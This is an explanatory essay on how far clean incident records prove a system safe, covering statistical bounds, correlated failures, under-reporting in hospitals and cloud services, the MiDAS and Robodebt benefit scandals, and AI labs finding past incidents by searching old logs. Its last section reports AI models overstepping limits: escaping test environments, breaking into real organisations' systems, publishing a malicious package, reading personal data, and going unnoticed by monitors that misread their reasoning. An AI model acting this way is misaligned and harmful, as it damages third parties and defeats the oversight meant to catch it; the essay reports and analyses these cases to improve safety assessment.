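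These results depend on harm rates that Kaur assumed, because developers have published few estimates. They also describe a fixed list of prompts. Skilled testers who adapt their approach can learn far more from each attempt, so a short, well-targeted search can provide more evidence than a long clean history. As an illustration, if a testing campaign would break the worse model 90% of the time and the better one 10% of the time, one campaign that fails to break the model provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts at the 1-in-1,000 rate. The whole campaign counts as a single trial, however many prompts it contains, because each prompt depends on the answers to earlier ones.

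### Decisions that share a fault

The rule of three treats each of the 200,000 decisions as a separate trial. But software applies the same rule to many decisions, and if that rule is wrong, it is wrong for everyone it applies to. Five thousand clean decisions under one income rule may be little more than a single test of that rule.

*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) models this with one extra number, the chance that a failure on one decision is followed by a failure on the next. If failures are independent, this chance equals the ordinary failure rate. The table applies the paper's formula to a system with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

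| Chance that an error follows an error | Chance that 2,995 decisions are all clean |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 5% |
| 50% | 22% |
| 90% | 74% |
| 100% | 99.9% |

In the bottom row, the first decision determines all the others, so 2,995 clean decisions provide only as much evidence as one. In the 90% row, the agency would need about ten times as many clean decisions to reach the same bound. Salako and Zhao apply their method to a nuclear plant's protection system and warn that assuming independence can make an assessment "extremely optimistic". Assessors state how much they doubt independence, without needing to know how strong the dependence is, and the method returns the lowest confidence consistent with those doubts.

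Errors that share a cause may also be scattered among unrelated decisions. To account for this, survey statisticians divide *n* by a "design effect" of 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the average size of a group of related cases and *ρ* is the correlation within a group. Kaur calculates that groups of 25 prompts with a correlation of 0.1 reduce a test to about 29% of its apparent size. If the agency's 200,000 decisions fell into 200 groups of 1,000 with the same correlation, they would count as only about 2,000. The bound would rise from 3 wrongful refusals a year to about 300, the same as if staff recorded 1% of errors. Kaur warns that using the reduced number in place of *n* is only a first approximation.

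It can even be unclear what counts as a single trial. Kaur's example is the safety report for Claude 2, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The report describes harmful answers to 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and in one of the four cases about half of the answers were bad. The rate per answer matters because users receive individual answers, but the report doesn't give enough information to calculate it.

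### Updates and changes in the mix of cases

A clean run is evidence about the software version that produced it. If the agency releases a new version every month, each version makes about 16,700 decisions, and a clean month sets an upper bound of 36 wrongful refusals a year. With weekly releases, a clean week sets a bound of 156 a year. These figures assume perfect recording and exclude evidence from earlier versions.

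Discarding all the old evidence is too strict when an update is small, but the agency needs a reason to think the new version is no worse. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why such a reason is hard to find even for a bug fix. The benefit of a fix is often tiny. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. But the damage from a bad fix has no upper limit, because a programmer who removes a fault that almost never matters may add one that matters every day. Littlewood and Strigini think the only way to become confident in a fix is to run the software for a long time afterwards without a failure.

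Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate how much old evidence still counts when a system's surroundings change but its software does not. Their example is a self-driving car that has driven in winter and must now drive in summer. The assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous than winter, partly because bad conditions make up 9% of summer situations and 14% of winter ones. The assessor also starts out 80% sure, for each season, that the car fails in no more than 1 in 10,000 situations. After 200 clean summer situations, the assessor can justify at least 84% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Adding 1,000 clean winter situations raises that figure to 90%, as would about 120 more clean summer situations. The benefit of further winter driving then levels off.

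That exchange rate comes from one set of assumptions, and the paper leaves software updates to future work. But it does suggest a middle course, in which an agency counts old decisions for much less than new ones and states its reasons. In *R-BED*, Srivastava (2026) proposes recording an expiry date for each piece of evidence, along with the exact configuration that produced it and the parts it depends on. A change then invalidates only the evidence that depends on the changed part, so new wording in the refusal letter would not affect the evidence about the tax comparison. The configuration includes the model, prompts, data and permissions, so a supplier who replaces a language model has changed the system even if the agency has not touched its own code. Srivastava says that nobody has yet tested whether the scheme improves decisions.

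The mix of cases can change even if the system isn't updated. Suppose that 1,000 of last year's 200,000 applicants were self-employed, and that the system handled all of them correctly. For this group the bound is 3 in 1,000, not 3 in 200,000. If a large employer closes and 20,000 self-employed people apply next year, the clean record is consistent with an average of 60 wrongful refusals among them.

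Test designers meet this problem when they choose their cases. *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) studies software that estimates customers' ages at shop tills. The paper uses the exact bound to decide how many under-age faces the software must classify correctly. The test set covers only ages 12 to 17, because very young children are easy to recognise and would inflate the result. Even within that range, the paper treats the formula as a rule of thumb, because some ages are harder for real software to classify than others. Most of the 200,000 decisions in an agency's yearly total were also easy cases, never in danger of going wrong. More generally, Kaur states that a clean test places no bound on harm in use unless some assumption links the tested cases to the real ones.

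To allow for either kind of change, the agency has to know which version made each decision and what kind of case it was. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) recommends logging the software version, inputs and operating conditions each time a safety monitor makes a decision. The paper shows that records without enough detail about past failures can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. One such detail is whether the monitor raised a false alarm or missed a real danger. For the agency, the equivalent detail is whether an error was a wrongful award or a wrongful refusal.

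### Many rare kinds of error

A system can go wrong in many ways, each rare. If the record contains no errors of any kind, the bound of 3/*n* applies to their combined rate. Most real records contain some errors. An agency may have seen duplicate payments and misread dates but never a mix-up between two applicants with the same name, and it may want to know how common the errors it has not seen could be.

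The bound 3/*n* is too low to apply to every unseen kind of error at once, because when there are many kinds, one with a higher rate is quite likely to have gone unseen by luck. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) gives a correction for *M* possible kinds. With 95% confidence, every kind that has not appeared has a rate below ln(*M*/0.05)/*n*. This is the rule of three for one kind and 7.6/*n* for 100 kinds. The correction requires a complete list of the ways the system can fail. Colombi and colleagues prove that no useful bound fixed in advance can be valid if the number of kinds is unlimited, but they construct one from the pattern of observed errors.

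Separate checks can also miss a high total error rate. Suppose 100 reviewers each check a different set of 2,995 decisions for a different kind of error, and none finds any. Each kind's rate then has an upper bound of 1 in 1,000, but these bounds add up to 1 in 10. All 100 rates are very unlikely to be at their upper bounds, but the reviews alone do not prove that the total is small.

### Clean service after careful checking

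Engineers trust some software because it has a long clean history, and they have a better argument for doing so than the rule of three. Littlewood and Strigini first calculate what that history shows by itself. For an observer with no prior opinion, software that has run for a time *t*₀ without failing has a probability of *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) of running for a further time *t* without failing. One clean year gives a 50% chance of another, and a 10% chance of nine more. Some aircraft systems are required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. The observer would have to watch the software run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, to show even a 50% chance that it would run that long again.

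*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* describes a similar tension in IEC 61508, an international safety standard. The standard highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding class of software, but recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate extreme reliability.

Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, add evidence from before the software enters service. Assessors of aircraft software examine its requirements, design and code in great detail. They can't measure a failure rate of one in a billion this way, but they may become confident that the software contains no serious fault at all. Let *f* be the probability that it is fault-free, and *q* the chance that it fails on any one use if it is not. The chance that it survives *n* uses is then

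*f* + (1 − *f*) × (1 − *q*)ⁿ

Fault-free software never fails, so the result cannot fall below *f*, however large *n* is. Clean service adds to this by making it less likely that the software has a fault with a high failure rate. The table shows the effect if faulty software fails once in 1,000 uses.

| Probability of fault-freeness before service | After 1,000 clean uses | After 3,000 clean uses |
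|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 69% |
| 90% | 96% | 99.5% |

With the stronger starting point, the software has a 99.5% chance of running without failure for the next million uses. An observer with no prior opinion would put that chance at 0.3% after the same 3,000 clean uses. Most of the confidence in the first estimate comes from the earlier checks. If faulty software would fail only once in a million uses, 3,000 clean uses would barely raise the initial 90%.

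Regulators can also approve an aircraft's service in stages. Rushby and colleagues suggest that test flights, perhaps 1,000 of them, need only justify the first six months with a small fleet. Those six months then become evidence for the next six with a larger fleet, and so on. They call this "bootstrapping". A clean record is valuable under this approach because each period of service has to support only a modest extension.

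The argument depends on how good the estimate of *f* is. Rushby and colleagues present the argument as a theory of why certification works, and propose experiments to test whether the numbers are realistic and whether certifiers accept the reasoning. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, had already complained that the industry collects little evidence on this. For example, nobody counts how often a property that engineers "proved" about a program turns out to be false.

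### Applying the argument to AI systems

Machine learning weakens the prior assurance. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) observe in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that it rules out most of the established ways to gain confidence in a system before use, so assurance has to rely more on operating experience. For many models, the idea of fault-freeness does not apply. If a supplier reports that a model reads 97% of documents correctly, the model is already known to make mistakes. With *f* at zero, the survival formula reduces to (1 − *q*)ⁿ, the expression behind the rule of three.

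A single confirmed failure proves that software is not free of faults. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) examines what an assessor can claim after such a failure. If the assessor specified little about the software beforehand, the most cautious analysis treats any failure as a sign that the software is almost completely unreliable. With more detailed prior evidence, confidence can grow again.

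Bootstrapping also needs software that stays the same. If a supplier replaces the agency's model every three months, each version leaves service after about 50,000 decisions, and the next may have new faults. The agency could carry over some confidence if it had good reason to believe that each model was no worse than the last, though a model that scores better on average may still be worse for a small group of applicants.

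Finally, a clean record is good evidence only if failures would have been noticed and recorded. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, so the trustworthiness of whatever judges the results had become a more important limit. For a deployed system, the equivalent limit is the probability that staff record an error. If a reviewer starts out 90% confident that the system has no faults, 3,000 uses with no recorded errors raise that confidence to 99.5% if staff record every error, but only to 90.3% if they record 1% of them.

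A run of clean decisions is better evidence about a small control than about the model it guards. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini advised designers to put safety functions in simple, separate components so that assessors could analyse them. The agency could write a short program that holds back any refusal where the stated income is more than five times the figure in the tax data. Engineers can inspect every line, and the program can stay the same while the supplier changes the model. Its clean record would then build up across several versions of the model, as long as each new version made the same sorts of error. Only the hazardous cases that reach the program count as trials. If few arrive in ordinary use, the agency can add known bad cases.

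## How harmful events escape the record

Researchers who have compared incident records with independent evidence of harm have usually found large gaps in the records. Organisations lose cases at each step that makes up the recording probability (noticing, classifying and writing down), and the reasons differ from step to step.

### Errors that nobody notices

Automated monitors are better at detecting that a system has stopped than that it has given a wrong answer. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, used Microsoft's internal incident tracker to compare hundreds of thousands of incidents in generative AI services, such as the one that gives customers access to GPT models, with an equal number from other cloud services. The incidents dated from June 2020 to February 2024. People reported 38.3% of the generative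 AI incidents but only 13.7% of the others, and monitors detected the rest.

The gap exists partly because the generative AI services were newer. Almost half were still in development or preview, and engineers had adapted many of their monitors from older kinds of service. The generative AI services had about 26 distinct monitors for every 100 incidents that monitors detected, compared with 74 for the other services.

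Whether a failure gets recorded also depends on its type. Chen and colleagues classed 14.5% of the severe incidents they examined closely as "invalid inference", in which the model runs normally and shows no error message, but the result is poor or a content filter blocks the wrong thing. Users often have to point these failures out. A wrongful refusal at the benefits agency is similar, because the software completes every step and prints a letter.

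Making monitors more sensitive produces more false alarms, which leave engineers less time to investigate real incidents. Of the generative AI incidents that monitors raised, 11.0% were false alarms, compared with 3.8% in other services.

A record that relied only on monitors would have missed more than a third of the known generative AI incidents. Microsoft also gets help finding incidents from its customers, who include businesses that pay for the service and use its output every day. An organisation whose decisions affect people one at a time can expect less help from those people.

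People can report a machine's mistake only if they recognise it as a mistake. An applicant who is refused may not know that software made the decision, and she can't compare her result with anyone else's. She may conclude that the rules exclude her.

Some harm is spread too thinly for any one person to notice. If a system underpays 50,000 people by $2 a week, together they lose $5.2 million a year, but hardly anyone will check a difference of $2. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives a statistical version of the problem. Suppose a diagnostic device tells each of 100 patients that they have an 80% chance of a disease, and only 30 of them have it. No single prediction can be shown to be wrong, because one patient in five should turn out healthy even if the device is accurate. Someone can see the fault only by comparing all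 100 predictions with the diagnoses.

Staff may also stop looking for errors. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues that the most serious failures of deployed AI often look like ordinary operation, and that repeated satisfactory use leads people to rely on a system more than the evidence justifies. An organisation can then keep a human reviewer who no longer has the time, information or authority to find errors. The paper is a perspective and does not estimate how often this happens, but the mechanism is plausible, and it would reduce the number of recorded incidents as the controls got worse.

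### Errors that staff class as something else

Even after someone notices an error, it may go unrecorded because someone labels it "user error". Incorrect use by a customer was the root cause of 14.1% of the severe incidents that Chen and colleagues studied. Microsoft counted these as incidents, but a company with a rule that user errors are not incidents would have left them out.

The cause of a harmful event is often unclear until someone investigates, so a record limited to confirmed system faults will miss cases that no one has investigated yet. Babic and colleagues describe a patient whose heart analysis came back negative and who later developed serious chest pain. A further scan showed that the first result was wrong. The manufacturer reported an injury, then traced the mistake to a human analyst rather than the software. Babic and colleagues consider "injury" the wrong label because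 the device did not cause it. Their objection is fair if the aim is to judge the algorithm, but for an organisation that wants to know whether its whole process harms people, the report was right, because that process gave the patient a false result.

Software teams lose incidents when they record them only as bugs. A programmer who finds that a form field drops the last digit of a number will log a bug, fix it and close the ticket. Unless somebody asks how many decisions the faulty field had already affected, the organisation has no record of the harm.

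### Errors that staff do not write down

Even when staff know that an event belongs in the record, they may be too busy to report it, assume that a colleague will, or fear blame. Managers and lawyers also have reason to be cautious, because a written statement that the system harmed someone could become evidence in a lawsuit. Legal protection for people who report can reduce these fears, but it doesn't give busy staff more time to report.

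It is hard to measure how much fear of liability suppresses reporting, because people who keep quiet for that reason seldom admit it. The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) warned in its own research on hospitals that some might have withheld incident reports from its investigators because of concerns about confidentiality and liability.

### How much hospitals miss

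That research is probably the clearest measurement in any field of how likely a harmful event is to be recorded. US hospitals must track harm to patients if they want to treat people covered by Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people. HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) started from patients' medical records instead of incident reports. It used a random sample of 780 Medicare patients from the roughly one million who left hospital in October 2008. After an initial screening, doctors reviewed the records and identified 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient.

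The investigators then asked each hospital whether its incident reporting system contained the event. Hospitals answered for 293 events, and their systems contained 40 of them, or 14%. All 189 hospitals that responded had a reporting system, and the administrators investigators interviewed relied heavily on theirs. Severity made no significant difference to whether an event was reported. Staff had reported 2 of the 18 events that ended in death or permanent disability.

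The investigators asked administrators why each event was missing from the record. The table approximately matches their answers to the steps between an event and the record. The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding.

| Administrators' explanation | Share of all events | Step at which the event was lost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff reported the event | 14% | None |
| Symptoms appeared after the patient went home | 5% | Noticing |
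| Staff saw no error | 12% | Classing |
| Expected outcome or side effect | 12% | Classing |
| Little harm, or staff had remedied it | 11% | Classing |
| Not on the hospital's mandatory list | 9% | Classing |
| Happens often in hospitals | 8% | Classing |
| Patient had a history of similar events | 4% | Classing |
| Staff did not see it as reportable, no reason given | 2% | Classing |
| Staff usually report such events but did not | 25% | Writing down |

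On these figures, staff could have noticed about 95% of the events, regarded 40% of those as reportable, and reported 37% of the reportable ones. Multiplying the three gives the overall 14%. Most of the unreported events were missed because of judgements about what counts as harm, but better definitions alone would not have closed the gap, because staff reported only 37% of even the kinds of event they normally report.

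The breakdown is less certain than the total because administrators were explaining, two years after the event, why other people had not reported it. The true share may also be higher than 14%, since hospitals may have had reports that they failed to find or chose not to hand over. Not every event resulted from a mistake, because some treatments harm patients even when staff do everything correctly.

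If a benefits agency had the same probability of recording a harmful event as the hospitals, it could record none in a year while wrongly refusing benefits to an average of up to 21 people a year. It might record a smaller share than the hospitals, because their staff watch patients for days, or a larger share, because it has a searchable log of every decision. The agency would have to measure its own recording probability to find out.

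Outside inspection did not correct the problem. Hospital accreditors told HHS OIG that their inspectors would examine how a hospital collected incident reports only if other evidence of a problem emerged. Inspectors were therefore unlikely to examine incident reporting at a hospital that recorded very little harm.

A 2025 follow-up, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, found a smaller gap among patients discharged in October 2018. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that 154 hospitals answered questions about 266 harm events. Of these events, 94 (35%) were in the hospitals' systems and 49% were not. The investigators could not tell for the other 16%. The capture rate was therefore between 35% and 51%, so the hospitals may have missed more than half of the events, as the headline says, but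 the data do not prove it.

Much of the apparent gain since 2008 may come from including events found by active searches, rather than from better reporting by hospitals. The newer study also counted events that other surveillance systems had captured, and reviews of medical records had flagged 54% of the captured events. Definitions were still a large part of the problem, as staff had not considered 46% of the missing events to be harm. Severe events were again no more likely than temporary ones to be recorded.

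### Medical devices that use AI

No study of comparable design exists for AI medical devices, so nobody knows what share of the harm they cause is reported. Two recent studies show that little can be learned from the existing reports. Manufacturers in the United States must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths and serious injuries linked to their devices, and about malfunctions that would probably cause either if they recurred. Babic and colleagues found 943 such reports for a set of 823 AI devices from 2010 to 2023.

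Two product categories, one for a system that identifies microbes and the other for a blood glucose monitor, account for 594 of the 943 reports. Babic and colleagues say that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of reports, but their table gives the top four product categories only 82%. Either way, most devices had few reports or none. Babic and colleagues warn against concluding that the heavily reported products are worse, because their manufacturers may be more diligent. The FDA's database also has no figures for how often people use each device.

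None of the reports give the location of the event, and 32% omit the date. Some failures would never produce a report. Babic and colleagues imagine software for sorting emergency patients that gives such poor advice that doctors ignore it. The doctors have no reason to tell the manufacturer, so the manufacturer has nothing to pass on to the FDA.

Manufacturers can recall AI medical devices even when a search of safety records finds nothing about them. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) searched for 903 AI devices in the FDA's database and in safety notices that manufacturers had issued in 18 European countries. They found nothing about 826 of the devices, yet manufacturers had recalled 22 of those 826, about half of the 43 recalls in the study.

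| | Devices | No report or notice | Share with no report or notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 43 | 22 | 51% |
| Not recalled | 860 | 804 | 93% |

An empty file is thus about 1.8 times as likely for a device that was never recalled as for one that was, so it is only weak evidence in a device's favour. The figure is rough because Ren and colleagues matched records by device and manufacturer name and may have missed some. A recall also doesn't prove harm, since a manufacturer may withdraw a device after finding a fault in its own laboratory. In that case, the absence of reports from patients would be accurate.

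### Public incident databases

Public databases of AI incidents are further removed from the harm than an organisation's own record. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the OECD's monitor finds incidents by scanning reputable news media, while the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository also accept submissions from the public. For an event to appear in any of them, a journalist or volunteer has to notice it, as well as the person harmed. The databases will probably include a chatbot that insults a celebrity but miss an underpayment of $2 a week and most errors inside companies that never publish their logs.

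External reports also omit events that internal systems miss. HHS OIG's *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported* found that hospitals were required to report an estimated 12% of harmful events to state-run reporting systems but reported only 1%. The hospitals' own systems had failed to identify most of the events that should have reached the states, so unwillingness to report was probably the smaller problem, though not a negligible one. In HHS OIG's 2025 report *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, hospitals had captured 15 events that they were required to report externally, but they reported only 5.

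The total in a public database can't serve as a failure rate, because the database doesn't count the decisions made and the share of failures it captures is unknown. Suppose two lenders each make a million automated decisions. The first makes 1,000 harmful errors, and 1% of them reach the press. The second makes 100, and 10% reach the press because the lender is a household name. The database has 10 entries for each lender, although the first harms ten times as many people.

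Trends are just as hard to interpret. If entries double in a year, the systems may have become more harmful, but more people may also be using them, or newspapers may have become more interested. The AI Incident Database has a leaderboard to encourage submissions, as Sidhu and colleagues note, so one volunteer could change the trend. Encouraging submissions is a sensible way to collect examples, and the databases are useful for learning how systems fail. But they can't measure how safe a supplier's systems are, even if the supplier cites its absence from them as a safety record.

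### Michigan's MiDAS

Two benefits systems show how long harm can continue while official figures look good. In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to detect fraud. The software compared claims with the quarterly wages that employers reported. It could spread those wages evenly across the quarter, so someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March appeared to have hidden earnings in March.

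MiDAS then sent the person a questionnaire, often through an online account that they no longer checked because their benefits had ended. If they did not reply in time, the system could find them guilty of fraud without staff looking at the case. The agency demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take it from wages and tax refunds.

The agency counted each of these findings as a detected fraud and a debt to collect, so a false accusation looked like a success. The number of appeals was a poor warning sign too, because many people who never saw the questionnaire also missed the appeal deadline.

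The people accused and their lawyers exposed the fault. A group of them sued in federal court in April 2015, and the agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings later that year, almost two years after it had started. Its staff then re-examined old cases and concluded that 93% of an initial batch of 22,427 automated findings were wrong. By August 2017, they had reviewed about 63,000 findings. The error rate was 85% for the roughly 40,000 the software had made alone and 44% for the rest, in which staff had played some part, so human involvement evidently helped somewhat but was a weak control.

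### Australia's Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services made a similar mistake on a larger scale. In 2016, after a pilot in 2015, it expanded an automated debt recovery scheme that became known as Robodebt. The scheme took a person's annual income from tax records and averaged it over the year's 26 fortnights unless the person supplied other evidence. But the law based benefits on what people earned in each fortnight. Someone who was unemployed for the first half of the year and earned A$26,000 in the second half would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which they had truthfully reported no income.

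Official sources gave some reassurance. In early 2017, the department acknowledged that about a fifth of the people who received a first letter owed nothing, but said this showed the process was working as intended. In April 2017, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, criticised the scheme's fairness and its communication with the public, but accepted that the debts were accurate based on the information the department had at the time.

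Few people could see the evidence against averaging. Members of the tribunal that heard benefits appeals began to reject averaged debts in March 2017. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, and the department did not appeal to the level where a ruling would have become public. Each decision corrected one person's debt and left the method in use. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that government lawyers had warned about the legality of averaging as early as 2014, and that officials had misled the Ombudsman.

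By the end of 2016, recipients had begun comparing their letters in public, and legal aid lawyers took test cases to the Federal Court in 2019. The government abandoned debts based only on averaging in November 2019, more than three years after the expansion and about five years after the legal warning. In 2020, it announced refunds for 470,000 debts, worth A$721 million. No official review produced an error rate like Michigan's, and in one sense none was necessary, because every debt that depended on averaging lacked a legal basis, even if the amount happened to be right.

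In both cases, many people knew that something was wrong. Their complaints and appeals went into individual case files, while managers looked at totals of fraud found and money recovered. An incident record compiled from those files would have had many entries within months.

### Harms that are hard to miss

Some kinds of harm are more likely to go unrecorded than others. A self-driving car's collision with a parked van or an outage at a payment company is harder to overlook than a wrongful refusal, so a record with no crashes or outages deserves more weight than one with no wrongful refusals.

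The hospital figures support this. Staff reported every patient fall in the 2012 sample, but only 1 of the 17 catheter-related events, such as infections. A fall happens at one moment, often in front of someone, and hospitals train staff to report it. An infection develops over several days and may have several possible causes. Similarly, monitors detected 86.3% of the incidents in Microsoft's conventional cloud services, where they can check for a rise in failed requests or an unresponsive server.

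Even an obvious harm enters the record only if someone classifies it and writes it down. A September 2025 study listed in HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* found that nursing homes had failed to report 43% of falls that led to major injury and hospitalization. Staff are unlikely to overlook a fall that puts a resident in hospital, so they presumably knew about most of the falls that went unreported.

Serious harm is not always conspicuous either, as the 16 unreported deaths and permanent disabilities in the hospital study show. Events are hard to miss when they are sudden and have an obvious cause. Organisations also tend to remove conspicuous faults early. Kasneci and Kasneci observe that people rarely adopt a system at scale if it looks broken, so the errors that remain in a widely used system are disproportionately those that are hard to notice. In 2026, searches of old logs at AI laboratories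 turned up incidents that nobody had noticed at the time.

An organisation should therefore estimate the recording probability separately for each kind of harm.

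## AI lab incidents found only by searching old logs

Until late July 2026, Anthropic had no record of a Claude model breaking into a real organisation's computer systems during a test. By September it knew of four such incidents, the oldest from January. It found all four through look-back searches, which check past logs for events that nobody noticed at the time. Anthropic has published enough about them to show why it had no earlier record and roughly what the searches may have missed.

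### The first search

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company then checked its own tests. On 23 July, staff began reviewing transcripts, the logs of what a model wrote and did in each test run. They stopped all cybersecurity tests that day because some transcripts suggested that Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day they had found three incidents, the earliest from April.

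All three incidents came from exercises in which a model had to break into a machine on a fictional company's network and retrieve hidden information. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company. In the remaining run, an unreleased research model compromised one company's application and stopped after concluding that the target was real.

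These six runs were among 141,006 that Anthropic reviewed, or about 1 in 23,500. That fraction isn't a failure rate for any control. Claude could have obtained internet access in all 141,006 runs, but the hazardous ones were those in which somebody had left a connection open by mistake, and the July report doesn't give their number.

Several organisations could have noticed the break-ins, but none did. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection, and Anthropic concedes that real-time monitoring or a closer reading of the logs would have helped. It notified the three affected organisations on 27 July, and the two it managed to reach had not detected anything. The public registry that hosted the malicious package removed it automatically after about an hour, which limited the harm but did not alert Anthropic.

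### The batch that the search missed

Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across the set in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. In its assessment of 9 September, Anthropic says it had relied on an "agentic search", in which an AI model does the searching, because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

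The overlooked set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the model made its own exercise impossible to finish and tried to abandon it, but a flaw in the test kept it from leaving. It then broke into an outside organisation's system, gained administrator-level access and read one person's personal information. The run ended only when the model ran out of computing budget.

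The July search seems to have missed the January incident because it covered too few runs. Later searches found no further break-ins among the 141,006 runs it did cover, and a more sensitive scan of those runs would not have found the January incident. Comparing the searched transcripts with an independent list of all test runs, such as billing records, might have shown that some were missing.

The four incidents also give a rough measure of how well ordinary reporting worked. If each incident had a probability *r* of being recorded, the chance that all four went unrecorded is (1 − *r*)⁴. That chance falls to 5% when *r* is about 53%, so the incidents rule out only recording probabilities above that. The true probability was probably far lower, because nobody was monitoring the runs as they happened.

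In March 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, and said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks "without major incidents". The January break-in does not contradict this, because it happened in a test and involved an early version without the released model's safeguards. But the same reasoning would have failed for Anthropic's tests, which had an equally clean record even though the break-in had already happened.

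### The wider search

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as it had searched before. The transcripts included non-cybersecurity tests, training runs and the logs of subordinate agents (copies of a model that handle part of a larger task). An automated scan first flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents again and, according to Anthropic, no others of similar or worse severity.

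Finding the four incidents again is some evidence that the search was sensitive. A search that catches each incident with probability *s* catches all four with probability *s*⁴, which is 5% when *s* is 47%, so the result rules out only a search that catches fewer than about 47% of incidents. Even that is generous, because the staff who designed the search already knew what the four incidents looked like and were unlikely to accept a method that missed them.

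The search may be much worse at finding unfamiliar kinds of incidents. If it would catch only one in five incidents of some such kind, thirteen could have occurred and the search would still have had about a 5% chance of finding none.

### Estimating how many incidents remain

Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many animals they have not seen. To count the fish in a lake, they catch some, mark them and put them back. Later they make a second catch and check what share is marked. If half of the second catch is marked, the first catch probably contained about half of the fish in the lake.

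The same reasoning works for two searches of old logs. The July search found three incidents, the wider search found four, and three appeared in both:

estimated total = (found by first × found by second) ÷ found by both = 3 × 4 ÷ 3 = 4

The estimate equals the number of incidents already known, which suggests that none remain to be found. It is also sensitive to small changes in the search results. If the wider search had found two of the July incidents and two new ones, the estimate would have been 6. The usual formula for the margin of error gives zero because the second search found every incident the first one did, but an estimate based on two searches and four incidents is still uncertain.

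We can see the uncertainty better by supposing that the wider search found four incidents at random from some larger total, and asking how often those four would include all three from July.

| True number of incidents | Chance that the four found include all three from July |
|---|---|
| 4 | 100% |
| 5 | 40% |
| 6 | 20% |
| 7 | 11% |
| 8 | 7% |
| 9 | 5% |

By the usual 5% convention, the results of the two searches are consistent with any total from four to eight incidents. That range assumes that every incident was equally easy to find and that the searches were independent, and neither was true. The first search, in July, could not have found the January incident because it didn't cover those transcripts. Both searches looked for signs that a model had reached the internet, and both relied partly on AI models to find them. Both would probably miss an incident that left no such sign or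 that an AI reviewer tends to misread. The estimate would stay at four however many of these incidents there were, because they would not be in either count.

An AI reviewer can misread an incident. When Anthropic ran the three incidents from its July report through new monitors that read a model's reasoning, the monitors caught two but missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. The wider search used a different procedure and did find the incident, but the monitors' miss shows that a reviewer can repeat the error of the model it reviews.

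### Less severe events

Anthropic's conclusion about the wider search covers only incidents at least as severe as the four incidents. A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported milder events, in which models ran commands on a server without permission, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions on data and web tools. Some of the sites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found so far had "minimal real-world impact".

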